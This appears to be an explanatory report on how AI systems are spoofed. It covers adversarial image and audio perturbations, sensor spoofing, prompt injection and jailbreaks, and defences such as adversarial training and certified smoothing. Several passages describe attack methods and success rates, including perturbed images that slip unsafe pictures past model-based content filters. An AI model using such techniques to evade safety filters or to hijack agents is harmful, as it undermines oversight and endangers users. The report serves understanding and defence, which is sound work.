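# How AI Systems Are Spoofed and What Users Need to Know

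## What spoofing an AI system means

Spoofing an AI system means feeding it false or manipulated input so that it perceives or does what an attacker wants. An attacker can do this by controlling the images, sound or text the system receives, without breaking into a computer or changing any code. Possible targets include a car's camera software, a bank's face check and a chatbot that reads email.

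Putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a car is a simple example of spoofing. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands on the roof of an empty parking structure. One car displayed an ordinary stop sign in all three runs, but failed to display it in three more runs with printed stickers on the sign. The researchers had designed the sticker pattern using a publicly available image-recognition model, without knowing the car's software. Most of the other combinations of car, sign and sticker they tried had no effect.

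### The path from the world to the user

An attacker can interfere with an AI system at any stage of its operation. In the stop sign example, light reflects off the sign, a camera turns the light into numbers, and software resizes and cleans up those numbers. A model, the trained part of the system, then identifies what the picture contains. Other software uses that output to select a response, and the driver sees the result. A chatbot that summarises web pages goes through similar stages, but it downloads a page instead of photographing a sign.

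Altering physical objects is often the cheapest way to start, since a sticker costs little and needs no access to the car. Sensor spoofing leaves the objects alone and sends the sensor a false physical signal. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, can record points in empty air if pulses from an attacker's laser reach it at the right moment. An attacker can also target the data just after it leaves the sensor. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Video injection bypasses the camera in a similar way by feeding fake footage into an identity check. Much of the research covers these early stages. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), which reviews attacks on robots that run on large AI models, lists sensors and perception as the entry point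 in 29 of 58 recorded attacks, though it notes that researchers have tested these attacks less thoroughly in the real world than on digital data.

Preprocessing that looks harmless still changes the input. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made images containing a written instruction that their test could not recover at 512 by 512 pixels. The instruction became readable to the model after software shrank the image drastically. The attack depends on that degree of shrinking. It worked 17.68% of the time on average when the reduced image still measured 128 by 128 pixels, and only 5.60% at 336 by 336 pixels.

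The model then processes the input. For a camera picture, it typically returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object. Spoofing changes the input without altering the model.

What happens next depends on the downstream software. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, describe a chain of perception, planning and control in which each module relies on the previous one being correct, so an error can pass to later modules and sometimes grow. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate review of 121 papers, trace how a phantom car might cause hard braking. Making a false object appear directly in front of the vehicle is the obvious method, but placing one closer than five metres is difficult against modern LiDAR. A phantom at middle distance may work instead if it moves and persists over many frames. Tracking software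 follows it, prediction software extends its path until it conflicts with the car's own, and the planner makes the car brake.

The same chain can also stop an error. Many cars combine camera, LiDAR and radar readings before acting, so a false reading from one sensor has to outweigh the others. Khan and colleagues caution that attackers can also target the rule that reconciles the sensors.

The user, who relies on the output or hands the system a task, is at the end of the path. Here the attacker exploits the user's trust. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration in which planted text made a chatbot coax the user into revealing their name, which then went to the attacker.

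### Why an accurate model fails on chosen inputs

A trained model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. To make it recognize cats, developers run labelled pictures through the formula and let a training procedure adjust the numbers until the answers match the labels, rather than writing a rule for what a cat looks like. They then measure accuracy on pictures they kept out of training. Those pictures usually come from the same kind of source as the training pictures, so the score measures performance on ordinary inputs, while an attacker can look for inputs of any other kind.

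A model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on every input altered to fool it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on an image network that labelled 94.78% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% under a standard set of attacks that could shift each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The change itself is called a perturbation.

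Their explanation is geometric. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats take up very little of that space because they vary in only ten to twenty or so independent ways, depending on the measure. The set of all inputs that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence varies in about 3,060 independent ways by one measure and at least 500 by another, and it includes patterns that look like noise to a person. A region that large passes close to nearly every point in the space, so a small change to a picture of a dog can make the network label it a cat. Ordinary training does little to prevent this, presumably because the training pictures all come from the small part of the space that real photographs occupy.

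Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The region that matched a string of gibberish was as large as the region that matched "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions withstood attack better. This is a correlation, and there are other possible explanations. One is that models rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the input can erase.

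*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a proof by Shafahi and colleagues which suggests that this weakness may be unavoidable. For any classifier, as the number of input values grows, it becomes almost certain that a given input is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within a small distance. However, the proof requires the data to be fairly spread out, so it may have little bearing on photographs that vary in only twenty ways, which are not. Human vision is another reason to doubt that the weakness is unavoidable, since the perturbations that fool these networks do not fool people.

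### Goals, knowledge and access

The stickers on the stop sign were a hiding attack, which keeps a system from detecting something that is there. An appearing attack makes it detect something that isn't, such as a speed limit sign on an empty roadside. People who spoof identity checks usually want to pass as someone else, or at least avoid being recognised. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks or presented deepfakes and pictures of others. An attacker who targets an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools, may want to control what it does, for instance by planting text that makes an email assistant forward private messages.

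Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal numbers, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. Few outsiders know this much about a commercial product. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly because they show the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. An attacker who can see the outputs can keep altering the input and watch how the answers change, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. An attacker who can't see them can build an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. This effect is called transfer, and the stop-sign stickers relied on it. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its internal numbers.

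Real attackers often skip the calculation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images.

An attacker's access to a system is separate from their knowledge of it. Someone who knows everything about a car's software may have no way to alter its camera feed, but a prankster can put stickers on a road sign without knowing anything about the software.

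### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores inputs, from generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. It then classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, but in December 2026 its website still listed the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues.

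NIST describes attackers' goals in computer security terms. An attack on availability stops others from using the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly in the way the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise extracts restricted information. For generative AI there is also misuse, which means getting around the limits the system's owner has set. Most spoofing, including hiding, inventing and impersonating, is an integrity violation. Taking over an agent's action can serve any of these goals, since the attacker might make the agent leak a file or waste the system's time.

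| NIST's term | Term used here | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Adversarial example; presentation attack (a fake face, voice or fingerprint shown to a sensor) | The input to a finished model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Web pages, emails or documents that the model reads |
| Poisoning attack | Outside spoofing | Training data, or the model itself |
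| Jailbreak | Outside spoofing | The attacker's own messages to the model |

Some of this report's terms don't exactly match those in NIST's taxonomy. NIST uses "prompt injection" for both planted text and instructions that users type themselves, but this report uses it only for planted text. The taxonomy has no separate class for sensor spoofing, but it counts LiDAR data as a form of image, so a phantom obstacle would presumably fall under evasion. In video injection, the fake footage is evasion, but getting it past the camera looks more like conventional hacking, which NIST leaves to other taxonomies.

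### What falls outside spoofing

A car can miss a stop sign without anyone interfering, because cameras perform poorly in low light and every model makes some mistakes. NIST leaves such errors out of its taxonomy because they involve no adversary. They occur at a rate that ordinary testing can estimate. An attack can have the same result for the driver, but the odds of an error are different because the attacker looks for an input that causes one and can present it repeatedly.

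Poisoning happens earlier than spoofing, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations, and users corrupted it within 24 hours. Poisoning and spoofing overlap in a backdoor attack, where the attacker plants a trigger pattern during training and later shows it to the finished model. The second step resembles spoofing, but it works only because of the earlier tampering.

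A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a chatbot break its rules through prompting. The wording can look much like prompt injection, and some techniques work for both. The difference is that the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, while in prompt injection a third party plants the text and the user is often the victim.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Which of the two is counted can greatly change the result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that scored 89% and 31%. For the higher score, a request counted as a success if the method could pick out one answer that passed after 392 tries. For the lower score, the method got one answer per request. If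 a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Both ways of counting are valid, and the relevant one depends on whether the attacker can retry unnoticed or gets only one chance.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is easy with a stop sign, because the display either shows the sign or does not. For chatbots, researchers often use another model as the judge, and such judges make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

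A success rate can describe an attack on a model alone or on a whole product, and Zhang and colleagues write that "component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm". Zhao and colleagues' shrunken images succeeded an average of 58.75% of the time against four vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. When the researchers tried such images on an agent that browses the web, the images changed what the agent did in only about 4% of cases.

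An attack's success rate per camera frame can differ from its success rate on the road. In three of the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the software kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it. If an attack meant to hide a sign fails for the first half of the approach and works for the second, it succeeds in 50% of frames but never on the road, because the car has already stored the sign. A fake sign detected in half the frames would always succeed, because one detection is enough. If the car has five chances to detect a sign and each attack has a 50% chance of working each time, hiding a sign works about 3% of the time and inventing one about 97%, assuming the five chances are independent, which they may well not be. The car that missed the stickered stop sign had this kind of memory, so the stickers must have worked for practically the whole approach.

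## How small changes to an input change a model's answer

Much of the research on adversarial examples grew out of changes to images that people could not see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that an image network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, and it was usually too faint to notice. After such changes, one network labelled a set of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The researchers named the altered images adversarial examples.

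Random noise has a much weaker effect. On pictures of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, deliberately chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still got 51% of them right. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation for the difference and a much faster way to compute the changes.

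### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the input to make the loss larger. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem, which for the most common kind of limit looks like this:

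maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), with every *δ*ᵢ between −*ε* and +*ε*

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the perturbation and *L* is the loss. The bound *ε* is the most that any single input value can change. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so researchers often write *ε* as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning that no value changes by more than 8 levels. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer minimises the loss for that answer instead.

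The bound on how much each pixel may change is only a rough measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph one pixel to the left can exceed it, although a viewer would see no difference. A sticker also exceeds it because it changes a few pixels a great deal, so printed attacks work under other limits.

### One step, then many

The attacker needs to know which way to move each input value. The gradient of the loss gives this information. It is a list of numbers, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, one for each input value, and each shows how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For small changes, the loss follows almost a straight line:

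*L*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *L*(*x*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*δ*ₙ

The attacker can choose each *δ*ᵢ separately. The best choice is to raise the input value by *ε* where *g*ᵢ is positive and lower it by *ε* where *g*ᵢ is negative. The perturbation is therefore *δ* = *ε* × sign(*g*), and the loss rises by about *ε* × (|*g*₁| + … + |*g*ₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes little compute because it uses the same kind of gradient calculation as training.

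A linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, shows why the effect is so large. Suppose the model has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. If *ε* is 0.01, or 1% of a pixel's range, changing one input can move the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. An attacker who changes every input in the direction that lowers the score can lower it by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05.

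Suppose a model answers "cat" when the score *s* is above zero, and its confidence that the picture shows a cat is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)). A picture with a score of +2 gives 88% confidence. Random noise changes that confidence by about half a percentage point. A deliberately chosen perturbation lowers the score to −3 and the confidence to about 5%, though it changes no pixel by more than 1%.

An attacker's chosen changes shift the model's output in proportion to the number of inputs, while random changes shift it only in proportion to the square root of that number. With weights of the same size, a larger image therefore gives the attacker a greater advantage over random noise. So a model can cope well with noisy pictures and still have no resistance to an attack.

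Real networks failed in much the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the one-step method to handwritten digits with *ε* at 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. This is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Deep networks are curved, however, so the best direction at the start may no longer be the best once the perturbation has reached its full size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

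*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* × sign(*g*ₜ))

The step size *α* is smaller than *ε*. The symbol Π stands for projection, which takes any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original and puts it back at the limit. In practice the attacker also keeps every pixel within its valid range.

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so such a search could easily stop at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended far apart but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The results support this but don't prove it, since there could be a rare and far more damaging perturbation that none of the searches came near. PGD has become a standard test, and developers also use it to make examples for training more resistant models.

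### Attacks without the model's internals

Both methods need the gradient, which an outsider cannot calculate for a commercial model. But if the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can try changes to the input and keep each one that lowers the score for the correct answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls this a score-based attack.

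Testing 10,000 pixels one at a time would take 10,000 queries, so practical methods change many at once. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a random search that adds square-shaped changes to the image. In tests with 1,000 images on three well-known image networks, it failed less often than the other score-based attacks, with a failure rate of 0.0% on two of them. On several models it even outperformed PGD, which had full access to the model, presumably because some models' gradients are a poor guide to effective changes.

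Some services return only a final answer. An attacker then learns nothing from most small changes, because the answer stays the same until the input crosses a boundary. Yan and Yin call attacks on these services decision-based. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, puts the number of queries needed at dozens with scores and thousands without them. Withholding scores therefore slows an attacker down and leaves a longer record of queries, but doesn't stop the attack.

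In a transfer attack, the attacker makes a perturbation using one model and applies it to another, without querying the target. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations made for one digit-reading network raised a smaller network's error rate from 0% to 20.3%, while random noise about one and a half times as strong left it at 0%. Perturbations made for the smaller network caused only 6.6% errors in the larger one. A fair share of the perturbed images also fooled networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Attackers now usually make perturbations using several substitute models at once, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

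### The same method on sound

The derivation also applies to sound, because a digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of speech. A speech recogniser's loss measures how far its output is from a given transcript. An attacker can choose a false transcript and change the recording to lower the loss for it, while keeping each number within *ε* of its original value. If the linear model above took one second of sound as its input, a chosen change would have about 126 times the effect of random noise.

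*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers had already demonstrated adversarial examples in voice recognition. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) included audio examples in its tests of models that relate different kinds of input to one another. A fixed *ε* is an even worse guide to what people notice in sound than in pictures, because the same faint hiss may be obvious in a pause and inaudible under music.

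### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about what causes this weakness. The very large regions that Salvatore and colleagues measured around each label describe it but don't explain why training produces it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation is widely accepted.

**Local linearity.** Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like the linear model above because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The success of their one-step method supports this, as does the failure of truly linear classifiers under attack. The error rate of one linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens rose from 1.6% to 99% when it was attacked.

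Later measurements count against the strict form of the argument. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial example lie on different pieces. The network also bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A looser version of the argument may still hold, because the one-step method only needs the gradient to point in roughly the right direction.

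*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that the perturbations contain real information. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label. These patterns include what the paper calls non-robust features, which are faint, mean nothing to a person, and can be reversed by a small change to the input.

To test the idea, researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a random class for each training image. They slightly changed the image until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new model on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.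 In a harder test, they gave all the training images from each class the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The model still got 43.7% right.

This account also explains transfer, since models that learn from similar data should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original model's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

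This explanation does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, built adversarial examples that do not use such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are generally useful, because the experiments extracted them from models trained with labels.

A training set large enough to make a model accurate may be too small to make it resist attack. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for an artificial problem in which a model must separate two overlapping clouds of points in *d* dimensions. One example can be enough to classify 99% of new points correctly, but resisting perturbations of a fixed size takes roughly √*d* times as many examples, whatever the learning method. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which would make √*d* about 55.

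A similar gap appeared in a real network. After training on adversarial examples, the network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but on only 47% of new ones. Without attacks, it classified about 87% of new pictures correctly. This gap is consistent with a shortage of data, but the proof may not extend to photographs. In a second artificial problem, where every value was either +1 or −1, a simple rounding step removed the need for extra examples.

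Gorton and Lewis suggest that small changes can alter a model's answer because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is normally harmless, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their interference adds up on a single target, much as the small shifts add up in the linear model.

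In a toy network that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units, more sharing of units between features made the network easier to attack, and training the network to resist attacks reduced the sharing. Gorton and Lewis found signs that this training also reduces sharing in ResNet18, a real image network. They could not directly change the amount of sharing in ResNet18, so they could not test whether sharing makes it easier to attack.

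*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the effect of small input changes to non-robust features. A toy network with 30 strong and 70 weak features dropped exactly the 70 weak ones after it was trained against attacks. This is less surprising given that Elimadi had made the weak features 30 times fainter than the strong ones, so an attack could easily overwhelm them.

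These accounts are largely compatible, because linearity is about how tiny changes add up, while the others are about why the model is sensitive to those changes. The relabelling experiment is probably the strongest evidence, because it is hard to see how a model could learn to recognise real cats from meaningless glitches.

### Effects on human judgement

If perturbations contain real information about the wrong class, people might pick up some of it too. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a study from Google and its AI company DeepMind, tested this in several experiments. Three of them had about 390 participants each. People saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose, with no time limit, which looked more like a given object, such as a cat.

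In one of the three, the photograph showed something other than the object in question. One copy had a perturbation that pushed networks towards answering "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping keeps the perturbation's strength but misaligns it with the picture. Participants chose the first copy 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance (95% confidence interval). The effect grew as *ε* rose from 2 to 16 levels out of 255.

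*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that altered images biased people's choices even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels on a 0-255 scale. Participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, and they still saw the original object clearly. A perturbation that completely changes a network's answer therefore only biases people's guesses when they are forced to choose.

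An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found less agreement between people and networks. People seldom chose the same label as the machine for an adversarial image, and agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the answer options. Some participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The flipped copies in the later study partly address this concern, since both copies show the same scene in nearly the same colours.

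### Perturbed images against current multimodal models

Most leading chatbots are now multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text. Attacks on commercial multimodal models rely on transfer, sometimes aided by queries. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 multimodal models using images prepared without querying any of them.

Each attack started with a source picture and an unrelated target picture. The researchers perturbed the source until three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, represented it much like the target. They then asked the multimodal model to describe the result. The attack succeeded if another language model rated the description close enough to a description of the target. Perturbing one image took about four minutes on a single graphics card. The table gives the success rates on six commercial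 models at two sizes of perturbation.

| Model | Success at *ε* = 8/255 | Success at *ε* = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 52% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 79.7% |

At the larger size, the average success rate across ten commercial models was 77.1%, and the lowest was 62.3%, for MiMo V2.5. Among 14 other widely used models, success rates ranged from 49.2% for Seed 2.0 to 95.5% for LLaVA v1.6. These rates depend on a language model's rating of how similar two descriptions are, but Nie and colleagues also asked six of the commercial models questions with known answers. The six models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the original images to 16.1% on the perturbed ones.

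Newer models seem to resist older attacks. The 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack reported over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the new tests, M-Attack succeeded only 29.1% of the time against GPT 5.4, although the two papers may not count success in the same way. The newer attack overcame most of whatever resistance GPT 5.4 had gained, succeeding 77.2% of the time with the same three public substitutes. It uses them better, matching the source to the target at several late stages of processing inside each one, while M-Attack matches only the final output.

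Letting a model reason for longer did not help it resist the attack. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, a difference that could be chance. The researchers also used the attack to try to get violent, sexual and other unsafe pictures past a model acting as a content filter. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe originals but only 9.1% of the perturbed versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share caught fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

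Querying the target model can raise the success rate further. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes an attack that covers parts of an image, tracks how a model's answers change, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that affect those answers most. Across GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attack reached up to 93% success when it used an open model for this step and never queried the target, and up to 97% when it queried the target. Both figures are best results rather than averages, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

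The attacker's access to the model mattered more in *ADVEDM* (2025), which describes two attacks on models that control robots. The attacks target chosen objects in a scene rather than replacing the whole description. In tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, their success fell by about 20% and 30% when the attacker had no knowledge of the model instead of partial knowledge. Precisely changing one object probably depends more on the details of a particular model than changing the whole scene does.

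In all of these tests, the model received the altered image as a digital file. The changes contain no readable instructions. Their effect depends on small differences in pixel values, which printing and photographing the image could easily disturb.

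## Making models harder to fool

Developers can train a model on inputs altered to fool it, prove that small changes cannot alter its answer, or add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. All three have drawbacks, and only the proof comes with a guarantee. Many other defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct label for adversarial examples as well as for ordinary pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

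min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with every *δ*ᵢ between −*ε* and +*ε*

Here *θ* stands for the model's adjustable numbers, *f* is its output and E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the previous section. For each training picture, the software runs ten steps of PGD and then adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered picture. When the same picture comes up again, the software attacks the updated model, so the perturbations target the model's current weaknesses.

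Training on a fixed collection of attacks does not work nearly as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model trained in roughly this way. Planted instructions succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test, but 96% when the researchers searched for new wordings.

With ten steps of PGD, each training step takes about nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also needs much more data, as the proof by Schmidt and colleagues suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million computer-generated pictures. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny.

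That model leads RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures a model still labels correctly under attack. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 entries from selected years, with *ε* at 8/255.

| Entry | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
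| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four. The 2024 model still ranked first in April 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%. Results are better on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, though attacks there are usually limited to pixel changes of only 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy for a model with a billion adjustable numbers, trained on a billion images.

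The table understates how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. It shows a loss of about one point for the leading model, but the ordinary model it uses for comparison is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same network design, the robust models were on average 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255), 14 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of images right. The leading robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking, which in most applications is nearly all the time.

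Training a model to resist perturbations can also make it worse at recognising images in bad weather. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report in *RobustBench* that an ordinary model correctly labelled 74.4% of 1,000 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly labelled between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog may be an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of image damage in the benchmark.

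It is less clear how well the protection works against attacks the training did not include. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) states that protection does not carry over from one kind of attack to another. The billion-image model is a partial exception. It beat the previous best results by about 13 and 14 points on two kinds of perturbation it had not trained on, although those earlier results came from models trained with the same kind of limit.

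### Randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy measures only how often known attacks fail. Salvatore and colleagues note that this is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed on more pictures. A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a bound for any classifier that copes well with random noise. The system makes many copies of the input and adds fresh noise, with standard deviation *σ*, to every value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the system returns the most common label. Let *p*A be the probability of that label on a noisy copy and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. Then the system's answer stays the same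 for every perturbation no longer than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.5, and the model labels 99% of noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so *R* = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

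The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can change only gradually. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog" directly in the attacker's path. If 1% of the cloud lies beyond that boundary, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker has to move the picture a distance of about 1.16 to tie the vote.

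A change of length 1.16 is small when spread evenly over a whole picture. It comes to about 5 levels out of 255 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and less than one level for each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture of the usual size. The leaderboard's attacks may change every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, which gives a length of 1.74, so the guarantee would not cover all of them. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values from 0 to 1, which gives a length of 1.73, so a sticker that covers many pixels is far outside the guarantee.

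The guaranteed answer can also be wrong. If 99% of the noisy copies of a cat picture get the label "dog", the formula certifies "dog" with the same radius. The system estimates the two probabilities from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate itself is wrong. Rotating or cropping a picture usually changes it by more than the radius, even when a person would hardly notice.

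Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures against perturbations with a length below 0.5. For the other 51%, the system either gave the wrong label or could not rule out a successful perturbation. Other proof methods can cover the leaderboard's limit, but the resulting accuracy is low. One 2020 network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and labels only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly.

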